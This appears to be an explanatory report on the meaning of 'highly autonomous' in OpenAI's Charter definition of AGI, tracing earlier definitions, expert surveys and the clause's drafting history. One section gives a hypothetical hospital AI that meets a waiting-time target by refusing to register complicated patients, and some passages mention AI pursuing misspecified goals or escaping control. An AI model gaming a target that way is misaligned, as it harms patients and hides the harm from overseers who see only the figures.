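# The autonomy clause in OpenAI's definition of AGI and its later reinterpretations

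## What the definition says and what "autonomous" can mean

In April 2018, OpenAI, the American company that now makes the chatbot ChatGPT, was a non-profit research laboratory with over $1 billion in funding, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, told the US House of Representatives that month that OpenAI's goal was to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also published the OpenAI Charter that month, a short statement of principles that is still on its website. It said the Charter came out of two years of work on its strategy, with feedback from people inside and outside the organization.

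OpenAI's Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term researchers use loosely for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, as opposed to a program that only plays chess. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, so OpenAI put its own in the sentence that states its mission. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

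In this report, "the autonomy clause" means the definition's first two words, "highly autonomous", and "the economic clause" means the part from "outperform" onward. OpenAI explained neither clause in the Charter, which has no glossary and no test for AGI.

### The economic clause, word by word

Both clauses describe "systems", in the plural, so it is unclear whether one AI must do most paid work or whether a collection of specialists, such as one for bookkeeping and another for radiology, could qualify together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) scores rival definitions of AGI on how well an outside judge could apply them. It describes economic definitions, including the Charter's, as covering collections as well as single systems.

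"Outperform" is a stricter requirement than "match". Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) sets beside OpenAI's, requires only that AI be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The comparison also depends on which humans are meant, since a program may draft better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than the average lawyer. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI against adults who have the skill in question. They match OpenAI's threshold to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of such adults, and most other definitions to the 50th. But the Charter doesn't mention a percentile, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, paraphrases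 the same clause as work "at or above human level", which again requires only a match. *AGI is not a milestone* makes the general point that quite ordinary systems outperform humans if the tasks are defined narrowly enough and the comparison group broadly enough.

OpenAI did not say whether "most" refers to kinds of job, hours or wages, or which year's economy counts. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, as ParrotRobot (2025) pointed out in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, but nobody would credit farm machines with half of today's economic value. ParrotRobot would therefore measure after the economy has adjusted, when AI must still be able to do more than half of the work that is valuable by then. Another user objected that this hides large changes, because work that becomes cheap shrinks as a share of the economy. Someone in 1800 who asked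 how much of the 2025 economy is mechanized farming would hear a tiny number and conclude that tractors never mattered. An AI that took over every present-day office job could meet the definition if measured against today's economy but fail to meet it later, if people had moved on to work it cannot do.

Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so a literal reading of "economically valuable work" includes work that needs a robot body. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021, but a business decision from 2021 is weak evidence of what a 2018 text meant. They also see a problem with the word "valuable", because a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and law or public opinion may prevent that however capable the system is. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects to using economic value as the yardstick,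 arguing that it treats other kinds of work as worth less. Looking after one's own parent would be an example.

Aguilera Briones lists five things that the clause "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" leaves open: occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time. The phrase "highly autonomous" seems to address only supervision.

### Why it is a conjunction

The adjective before "systems" and the relative clause after it are separate conditions, and a system has to meet both. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous but does only one job, so it meets the autonomy condition and fails the economic one. The reverse is true of a program that beats professionals at most kinds of desk work but needs somebody to tell it what to do at each step and check the result. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly describes existing AI as sometimes general but in need of constant oversight,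 and sometimes autonomous but limited in scope. Sarma and colleagues also accept that a system might count as AGI under an economic definition while lacking "autonomous goal-pursuit".

An old machine shows what the autonomy clause can exclude. In the early 1900s agriculture made up 70 percent of the world's work, and a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, remarks that OpenAI's definition would then have described the internal combustion engine. It would not have. A tractor needs a driver, and only the economic clause taken alone would let it in. (ParrotRobot's rule of measuring after the economy adjusts would also keep the tractor out, so the case does not prove that the autonomy clause is indispensable.)

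A serious objection to counting two conditions is that "outperform humans" may already mean "without help", which would make the autonomy clause redundant. If a person has to brief a program and check every step, the credit for outperforming humans may belong to the pair rather than the program. Aguilera Briones comes close to this view, writing that replacing a worker presupposes a position on autonomy, which the Charter's definition leaves "unstated". That is an odd description of a definition that opens with "highly autonomous", but it makes more sense given the criterion behind it, which is whether a judge can tell from the definition if autonomous goal-setting is required. With the Charter's definition, a judge cannot. Still, OpenAI did not write "unaided" into the economic clause, and reading the definition as two conditions makes "highly autonomous" add something to it. That is a reason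 to prefer this reading, though not a conclusive one, since the drafters of a mission statement may repeat themselves for emphasis.

### Three senses of "autonomous"

Autonomy of execution means completing a given task without human direction at each step. A courier given a parcel and an address has this kind of autonomy when they choose the route, get around a closed road and return after delivering the parcel.

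Autonomy of planning is wider. It means choosing tasks and intermediate goals under a broad instruction, over a long period. For example, the owner of an apartment building tells the caretaker to keep the place in good order and then goes abroad for a year. The caretaker has to decide what to do and in what order, such as fixing the boiler before painting the stairwell.

Autonomy of ends means setting one's own ultimate aims instead of taking them from whoever is in charge. For example, a caretaker who resigns to study the cello exercises this kind of autonomy.

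Research on artificial agents has long distinguished the last sense from the other two. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, separated executive from motivational autonomy, and a later lecture, Castelfranchi (2011), called having one's own goals the complete form. The courier and the caretaker would both have only executive autonomy. The distinction between them still matters because the owner abroad has delegated far more than the sender of a parcel and may not learn of a bad decision for months. *Autonomous Systems* (2018), an engineering paper from the same year as the Charter, treats the caretaker's abilities to choose among possible goals and plan how to reach them as central to autonomy. It does not count a thermostat, whose goals are fixed, as autonomous.

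Philosophers and engineers use the word differently. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that in AI and robotics it generally means operating without human guidance toward a goal that somebody else has set. A self-driving car, for example, decides when to brake but not whether driving people around is worth doing. Totschnig adds that in philosophy the term usually means what Kant called giving oneself the law, which is autonomy of ends. Official definitions conflict in the same way. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, quotes two of them. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own goal without outside intervention, whereas under the definition from the US standards agency NIST, human operators assign the goals. The ISO text dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence of what the Charter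 meant. If Totschnig is right about how AI researchers use the word, a document from an AI laboratory probably refers to autonomy of execution or planning. But this is a guess, because OpenAI did not choose between the senses in the text.

OpenAI's definition also does not specify how much autonomy counts as "highly" autonomous. Morris and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from no AI at all to a fully autonomous agent. At the second-highest level, the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some subtasks. That might count as "highly" autonomous, since in ordinary English "highly" means less than "fully". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) measures autonomy by how far an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. By that measure, an employee whose manager checks in once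 a month is not fully autonomous, though most people would call that employee highly autonomous. Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is independent of a particular party for a particular goal. For example, an AI might need nothing from its customer while its developer's staff watch it and can switch it off.

"Autonomous" could also describe either an ability or a permission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment, and notes that a highly capable system may work under close supervision. If "highly autonomous" describes a permission, the same software is AGI in an office that lets it work alone but not in one where a manager must approve each step. Reading the term as an ability avoids this problem. It also fits the Charter better, because OpenAI writes there of attempting to "build" AGI, and abilities are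 the part of a system that a laboratory builds.

### Three systems

Suppose the economy consists of 100 kinds of paid work, all counted equally, and that "most" means more than half.

| System | Human help it needs | Kinds of work at which it beats people | Economic clause | Autonomy clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person briefs it and checks every step | 60 | Passes | Fails |
| B | A single brief at the start | 60 | Passes | Passes |
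| C | None | 30 | Fails | Passes |

Only B meets the definition as written. Someone who quotes only the economic clause would also count A, although an employer who bought A would still need a person to work with it all day.

The result for B depends on what counts as a "single brief". B has shown only autonomy of execution if the brief is "translate this contract", but it has shown autonomy of planning if the brief is "run the payroll office this year". The result in the economic column depends just as much on the unit of measurement. If C's 30 kinds of work are the best paid and account for 55 percent of all wages, while B's 60 account for 40 percent, then C is now AGI when measured by wages and B is not.

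If the definition requires autonomy of ends, none of the three is AGI. B fails because it takes its aims from whoever wrote the brief, and C fails the economic clause anyway. A system would have to beat people at most paid work and also decide for itself what to pursue, and there may never be one that does both. Totschnig reports that the predominant view among writers on the long-term risks of AI is that an artificial agent cannot rationally change its final goal, because doing so would defeat that goal. An agent that cares only about winning at chess, for example, will win less often if it stops caring. If that view is right, no system could meet the Charter's definition on the ends reading. Totschnig disputes the predominant view and argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well come to revise its goal.

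The rest of the Charter fits poorly with the reading that an autonomous system chooses its own ends. OpenAI promises to use its influence over "AGI's deployment" so that AGI "is used for the benefit of all", wording that suggests something people use for their own purposes. OpenAI's later statement *Built for broad benefit* reserves "deciding what is worth doing" for people. Neither passage helps to settle whether "autonomous" refers to execution or planning.

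### What depends on the word inside the Charter

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it says it will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve this. The definition of AGI therefore sets the scope of the mission, but OpenAI's promise not to enable harmful uses is broader. It covers "AI or AGI", which would include system A.

The definition matters most for OpenAI's pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made the pledge because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

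Suppose such a rival will probably finish system A next year. OpenAI should stop competing now if only the economic clause counts, but it may continue under the full definition because A is not AGI. If the rival is about to finish B instead, the pledge applies on the execution reading, and on the planning reading if B can handle a broad brief. It does not apply on the ends reading, even though B outperforms people at most paid work. A stricter reading of "autonomous" therefore lets OpenAI keep competing for longer.

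OpenAI did not specify in its Charter who decides whether a system, its own or a rival's, counts as AGI. Its later agreement with Microsoft made the question a commercial one, reportedly with a threshold of $100 billion in profits. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists that threshold directly after the Charter's definition.

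## Definitions of human-level machine work before 2018

For two decades before OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, researchers had been defining advanced AI by the work it can do. Most of their definitions left unclear whether a person may help the machine. The Charter cites none of them, so similar wording is only weak evidence that they influenced OpenAI.

### Replacing people

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a conference paper about arms races, contains one of the earliest definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Such a system need not be conscious or work like a brain. The paper's examples of these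 operations include running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. METR, an AI evaluation organization, quotes this definition just before the OpenAI Charter's in its briefing *AGI*.

Gubrud's definition does not mention autonomy, but it allows little human help. If a machine pilot needed a person to check its decisions, the checking would itself be a phase of operations that needs human intelligence, and AGI would have to be usable there too. Gubrud's warning depends on machines working without people, who limit the scale of industry and war because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A war machine that runs without them has no such limits, though commanders could still order it into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud separately discusses the fear that machines will escape human control. The definition therefore covers autonomy in carrying out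 tasks and, in the case of the mine, in planning them, but it does not require machines to choose their own goals.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. AI passes Nilsson's test if it can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably, a lower standard than the Charter's "outperform". The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, convention planner and housekeeping cleaner, so the test covers both physical and desk work. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, ranks the test as harder than earning a university degree.

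Nilsson's test implies that a machine may have as much human help as a human employee would get. A receptionist has a routine and a manager nearby, so a machine could do that job with autonomy of execution alone. A convention planner may get a date, a budget and six months, so that job also requires autonomy of planning. Under this approach, nobody has to decide in the abstract how much autonomy is enough, but a score of 60 percent does not show how autonomous a machine is unless one knows which jobs it can do.

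The word "most" in the Charter's definition has a precedent in a survey that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people, including conference participants, members of the Greek AI association and the field's 100 most cited authors, and got 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it might associate the survey with a particular camp. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

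Müller and Bostrom later had doubts about "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. They published these doubts two years before OpenAI used the word in its Charter. Their definition does not mention human help. "Carry out" a profession suggests independence, since a lawyer who needed somebody to check every sentence would hardly be carrying out the profession, but respondents had to infer this.

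### What "unaided" adds

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter version of this definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They explain that this is stricter because machines must be both better at all tasks and cheaper, but they do not discuss "unaided", the only word in the definition about human help.

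The word "unaided" makes a difference even with the condition on cost. Suppose a bookkeeper costs $40 an hour. A program costs $2 an hour, but an accountant paid $60 an hour has to spend 15 minutes of every hour checking it, which brings the total to $17. If the resulting books are also better, the program and its checker beat the bookkeeper on both quality and cost, but they don't meet the definition because the program needs human help.

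The Charter's autonomy clause also excludes system A, the program that needs a person to brief it and check every step. If OpenAI had wanted only to exclude such programs, "unaided" would have been enough. "Highly autonomous" is looser in that it allows a little help, but it may also require autonomy of planning. "Unaided" requires only autonomy of execution, because it describes how a machine does a task that somebody has already chosen. The definition by Grace and colleagues requires planning because it covers "every" task, and running a company for a year is a task. The Charter's economic clause covers only "most" economically valuable work, so a system could be hopeless at running companies and still satisfy it. If the Charter requires autonomy of planning at all, that requirement must therefore come from "highly autonomous".

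The survey wording modestly supports treating the autonomy clause as a separate condition, rather than one already implied by "outperform humans". Grace and colleagues specified "unaided" machines, so they apparently did not rely on the comparison with human workers to convey "without help". The support is only modest because Müller and Bostrom included no such word and may well have assumed that the machines would work without help.

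| Definition | How much work | How well | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed | None, by implication |
| Nilsson, 2005 | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptably | What an employee would get, by implication |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | Not mentioned |
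| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | None |
| The Charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | Little, if "highly autonomous" refers to help |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from 2019, the year after the Charter, that asked when machines would "collectively" be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition specifies several things that the Charter's economic clause leaves open, such as which year's economy counts, but it has no equivalent of "unaided" or "highly autonomous".

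### How far wording moves the forecasts

Grace and colleagues also found that experts give very different dates for what looks like the same event. In May and June 2016, they surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 responded. Each respondent gave three points on a forecast, for example the years by which they thought the event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent.

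Respondents estimated that machines able to do every task were 45 years away. A subset was instead asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and estimated 122 years. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two estimates are 77 years apart.

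Comparisons between surveys are much weaker evidence about the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues expected less demanding definitions to produce earlier dates, and Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 fits that. But Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used Müller and Bostrom's definition with a larger group and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. Grace and colleagues give 2057 as the comparable figure for their own respondents, so in this case the less demanding definition produced later dates. They describe Walsh's question as almost identical to theirs, although his asks about most professions and theirs about every task. The surveys questioned different people, so nobody can tell how much of any difference is due to the wording. The comparison between tasks and occupations avoids most of this problem because both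 sets of answers came from the same pool of researchers in the same two months.

The gap has persisted in later rounds. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put the questions to 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. The date for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for every task, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and 2116 for every occupation, down from 2164. The dates for a 10 percent chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. These are the latest published results that allow the comparison. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, lists a 2024 round in its *FAQ*, but the results had not yet been published in October 2025.

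Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. People who got the occupations question had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made them more cautious. Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines even though they were told to consider only feasibility. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

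Answers also depend on the format of the question. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Because answers vary this much, a gap of decades between the dates for the two events does not prove that respondents had two different kinds of machine in mind. Nor can the gap show how much a condition on human help would move the dates, because the 2023 definitions of both events included the word "unaided".

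### Goals without jobs

After reviewing definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* that does not mention work: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information back.

In their formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses its next action in light of everything that has happened so far. Its score in that environment is the total reward it can expect:

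V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and E stands for the average over all the ways the interaction might go. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the sum finite.

They illustrate the idea with a game in which a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which earns an average of 50 cents a round. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

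In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent chooses all its own actions, so it has autonomy of execution. They considered building a goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would assume that the agent understands language. They chose to use reward instead, as people do when training animals. The agent always seeks more reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the agent does not have autonomy of ends.

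However, this framework does not exclude human help. A person who gives the agent advice can count as part of its environment. The agent can be anything, even "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard", so a program and the person who checks it could count as a single agent. The work also does not have to be useful to anyone, so an agent could score well on games and puzzles without doing anything that an employer would pay for.

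### OpenAI's wording before the Charter

In its December launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote about "human-level AI" rather than "AGI", and said that AI systems would in the extreme case "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". This standard includes unpaid intellectual tasks, which the Charter's economic clause does not, but it leaves out manual work and only requires AI to match humans. OpenAI also wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". The copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* has the same phrase, so OpenAI did not add it later. An extension of someone's will may act without step-by-step direction, but it does not choose its own ultimate aims.

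In June 2016 OpenAI (2016) published a set of technical goals under the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It planned to track its progress by measuring "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" across a wide range of environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. Apart from the reference to a user, this is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's definition, though OpenAI does not cite them. The reference to a user specifies whose goal the agent should pursue, and the word "intended" means that an agent would do badly if it followed the letter of an instruction but missed its point.

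Along with this metric, OpenAI announced a project to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. The user's answer would count as human help on a strict reading of "unaided", but OpenAI treated asking as part of what a good agent does. This suggests that in 2016 it did not think a capable agent had to work without consulting anyone.

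The grant-maker Open Philanthropy kept a copy of OpenAI's mission page from about 2017, which uses the term "AGI" but does not define it. OpenAI wrote there that its mission was to "build safe AGI" and distribute the benefits widely. It predicted that AGI would be the most significant technology humans ever create and that "the first AGIs" would have a greater impact than any earlier AI. Neither "autonomous" nor "economically valuable" appears on that page, in the 2016 goals or in the launch announcement.

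## How the clause was drafted and first explained, 2018 to 2019

The earliest known use of "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition is in a draft of the Charter that Sam Altman emailed to Elon Musk, his fellow co-founder, on April 2, 2018. Musk had left the board that February. Altman wrote that OpenAI planned to release the Charter the following week and asked for any thoughts. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine." The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

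### What OpenAI cut in the last week

In the draft, AGI meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". OpenAI removed "creative" before publication and kept "highly autonomous". It removed the word within eight days, since The Next Web quoted the shorter version on April 10. Clark (2018) appended a copy of the Charter to *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* on April 18. Apart from some hyphens and a numeral, that copy differs from the draft in only one other word, "diligently" for "assiduously" in a sentence about conflicts of interest.

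The cut changed the economic clause considerably. Suppose again that the economy consists of 100 kinds of paid work, 30 creative and 70 routine. Under the draft, a system had to beat people at 16 or more of the creative kinds, and routine work did not count. The published text requires it to beat people at 51 or more kinds of either type. A system that beats people at 60 routine kinds and no creative ones therefore passes only the published version, while one that beats them at only 20 kinds, all creative, meets the draft's requirement but not the published one.

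"Creative" also implied some autonomy. Somebody who tells an inventor what to do at each step has done most of the inventing, so a machine that outperforms people at creative work probably needs little direction. By contrast, a person can break routine work into steps and hand them over one at a time. After OpenAI cut "creative", the definition relied more on "highly autonomous" to require independence. The draft already contained that phrase, so OpenAI did not add it to compensate for the cut.

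Whoever deleted "creative" kept "highly autonomous" at the start of the same phrase. This is modest evidence that those words were not left in by oversight, but it doesn't show what they meant.

Musk seems not to have considered autonomy central to AGI. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports that when lawyers asked him at the 2026 trial to describe AGI, he said it is when AI becomes "as smart as any human". That answer leaves out both autonomy and paid work. But he gave it eight years after the email, and his two-word reply doesn't suggest that he had helped write the definition.

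### A year of drafting and no explanation

Greg Brockman, another co-founder and then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described how the Charter came about in *Greg Brockman*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. OpenAI had realized that building AGI would take billions of dollars, more than a non-profit could raise. Before choosing a new legal structure, it wanted its staff to agree on what they stood for, and it spent about a year compiling the Charter. Employees sometimes objected that a plan was going in the wrong direction. Brockman said that getting everyone to agree on a single document "wasn't trivial".

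Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research chief, told The Next Web that the capabilities, safety and policy teams had each contributed and that OpenAI had worked with other institutions on the principles. The words "highly autonomous" could therefore have come from a safety researcher, a policy specialist or an outside reader, and several people may have accepted them for different reasons.

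On its mission page of about 2017, OpenAI said that it meant to "build safe AGI", and a laboratory can work on its own project without defining it very carefully. In the Charter, OpenAI widened the mission to AGI built by anyone and promised to help a rival that got close first, which required some description of what counted as AGI. That is probably why OpenAI wanted a definition, though this is an inference from the two texts and does not explain why the definition includes autonomy.

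Altman did not explain the phrase "highly autonomous" in the email to Musk. Clark gave Congress the whole Charter without commenting on the definition. When Fridman asked about the Charter, Brockman talked about money, competition and the need to keep to the mission, not the definition's wording. If a drafter has explained the phrase elsewhere, for example in a spoken answer at a hearing, the explanation is not well known. The remaining evidence is how the drafters used the definition when they had to present it to other people.

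### Two definitions in one testimony

In June 2018 Brockman testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* begins with the Charter's full definition. Several pages later, under the heading "What is AGI?", he gave a "working definition" of AGI as systems "sufficiently advanced that they can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His examples of such work were starting companies, making business deals and writing books.

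Brockman gave this working definition when he set out to explain the term, though it may be just an abbreviation, since his audience already had the full version. "Sufficiently advanced" adds nothing to the economic clause, because any system that outperforms humans is advanced enough to do so. System A, which needs a person to brief it and check every step, would meet this definition unless "outperform" already means "outperform without help".

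Brockman's examples imply some of the autonomy that the working definition leaves out. A founder has to decide what to sell, whom to hire and what to do when the first customers don't pay, which takes autonomy of planning. If AGI must be good at starting companies, the working definition requires planning without mentioning it. On a strict reading, though, Brockman was listing things that valuable work includes, and a system might do most valuable work without founding a company.

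All three examples are also creative in a broad sense. Brockman added that AGI would have to be smart in a way unlike "our traditionally literal, uncreative computers". People at OpenAI were evidently still using the idea behind the deleted word two months after its deletion.

Brockman explained AI progress in terms of generality. He classified systems by how many tasks they can do and how hard those tasks are, and did not add a scale for autonomy. He described a stage between the AI of 2018 and AGI in which systems could automatically devise and perform chemistry experiments, or direct thousands of self-driving cars and drones across a city. Such systems would already need little human direction, but Brockman did not count them as AGI, which he put "even further along the spectrum of generality". This agrees with the Charter, under which autonomy alone is not enough, but it suggests that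 he saw breadth as what sets AGI apart. The abstract that O'Reilly published for a 2018 conference talk by Brockman also emphasizes the "increasing generality" of OpenAI's systems.

In one passage Brockman did connect generality with independence from people. He told Congress that OpenAI's systems had become more general because "we let the machine learn more on its own" instead of supplying human knowledge or guidance. He was describing how the systems were trained, and a program that learned chess without a teacher may still need a person to start it and choose its opponents.

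### "Automated systems" in March 2019

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that capped investors' returns. The same day, Brockman and Sutskever defined AGI as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" in *The OpenAI Mission*, a post on Brockman's personal blog. They asked readers to imagine a computer system that carries out demanding activities "with minimal human input". One example was a network of computerized doctors that would pool more clinical experience than any person could acquire and offer everyone cheap, excellent diagnoses.

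By then the Charter mattered to people other than OpenAI's researchers. The draft announcement that Altman had emailed to Musk five days earlier, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, said the new company's primary duty was to advance the Charter's aims. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that this duty came before their own financial stake. Yet the draft used the term AGI without defining it. The published announcement, *OpenAI LP* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2019), compared the breadth of AGI's likely impact with that of the computer. OpenAI signed its first investment agreement with Microsoft later that year.

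| Date | Document | What kind of systems | What they outperform humans at |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2018 | Draft emailed to Musk | "highly autonomous" | Most economically valuable creative work |
| April 2018 | The Charter | "highly autonomous" | Most economically valuable work |
| June 2018 | Brockman's testimony, opening | "highly autonomous" | Most economically valuable work |
| June 2018 | Brockman's testimony, working definition | "sufficiently advanced" | Most economically valuable work |
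| March 2019 | Brockman and Sutskever's blog post | "automated" | Most economically valuable work |

After OpenAI published the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever repeated the economic clause almost word for word, but the words in front of it took three forms in less than a year. This suggests they thought the exact wording of that phrase mattered little. It doesn't show that the idea of autonomy mattered little to them, because the post that drops the word "autonomous" still expresses part of the idea with "minimal human input".

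### A worker instead of a tool

Perhaps OpenAI wanted to exclude tools that only make people more productive, such as the tractor, which still needs a driver. If so, the clause requires the system to finish the work on its own, though someone else may choose what the work is.

The phrase "minimal human input" is the best evidence, because no drafter is known to have written anything closer to an explanation of the clause. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Brockman also described the old dream of AI research as being able to "automate human intellectual labor", which is different from assisting it. In his testimony, he placed AI "helping us design" drugs and cars among the systems that come before AGI.

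The clause also contrasts with OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement, which called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills". That phrase sounds like a description of a tool. The email archives show that Musk proposed it in slightly different words on December 8, 2015, and that Altman kept it when revising the paragraph. The phrase isn't in the Charter. OpenAI may have changed its mind about what AI should be, or the phrase may have been left out simply because Musk, who had advocated it, was gone.

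Some of Brockman's remarks fit better with the view of AGI as a tool. He told Congress that "teams of creative computers partnering with creative humans" would drive growth after AGI, and he told Fridman that he would ask an AGI for advice and treat the answer as one input. But these remarks are about how people would use AGI, and people could choose to work alongside a system that is able to work without help.

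The choice of "autonomous" is harder to explain, since Grace and colleagues' term, "unaided", would have conveyed this meaning more plainly. The evidence for the explanation is still fairly good, although the best piece dates from eleven months after the Charter.

### A warning about badly specified goals

The clause might instead identify what makes AGI dangerous. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting times, and the system does so by refusing to register patients whose cases look complicated. A manager who approved each step would stop this immediately, but one who saw only the monthly figures might be pleased with the results. The hospital left something out of the goal, and the system's autonomy allowed that small omission to harm people for months.

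If this is why OpenAI wrote "highly autonomous", the phrase covers a system's ability to choose its own means over a long period, but not to set its own ultimate aims. The danger comes from an operator specifying a goal badly, and a system that set its own ultimate aims would not depend on an operator's specification.

Clark came closest to connecting the definition's autonomy clause with safety. In testimony given the same month the definition was published, to which he attached the Charter, he described AI safety as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable while they act "with greater degrees of autonomy". In June, Brockman asked how to avoid systems that cause social harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal", and compared this to what happened to Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. In their 2019 blog post, Brockman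 and Sutskever listed AGI "pursuing goals misspecified by its operator" among their concerns.

It was one of three concerns, however. The other two were malicious people subverting an AGI after its release, and an economy that grows out of control without improving human lives. Neither obviously depends on how autonomous the AGI is. Brockman told Congress that the "core danger" was AGI's potential to cause rapid change, which could leave society in a bad position before anyone noticed. In the Charter, OpenAI worries about harmful uses, concentrated power, and a race that leaves no time for precautions, but does not connect any of these with autonomy.

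The comparison with Bear Stearns is also a problem for this explanation, because a bank staffed by people can pursue a bad goal as blindly as an autonomous machine can. The drafters certainly had this worry, but no direct evidence shows that it led them to choose these two words. Their references to operators are much better evidence against the ends reading than for a hidden warning in the definition.

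### The game-playing agents

In the spring of 2018 OpenAI was training AI agents to play Dota, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. The agents began with no knowledge of the game and learned by repeatedly playing against copies of themselves and keeping whatever worked a little better. The five-player version, OpenAI Five, played 180 years' worth of games every day, according to Brockman. He told Congress that it "devises long-term plans".

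Drafters who had such agents in mind could easily have written "highly autonomous". Nobody directs the agents during a match, so they have autonomy of execution, and they also have some autonomy of planning within the 45 minutes. The people who train them set their ultimate aim, which is to win.

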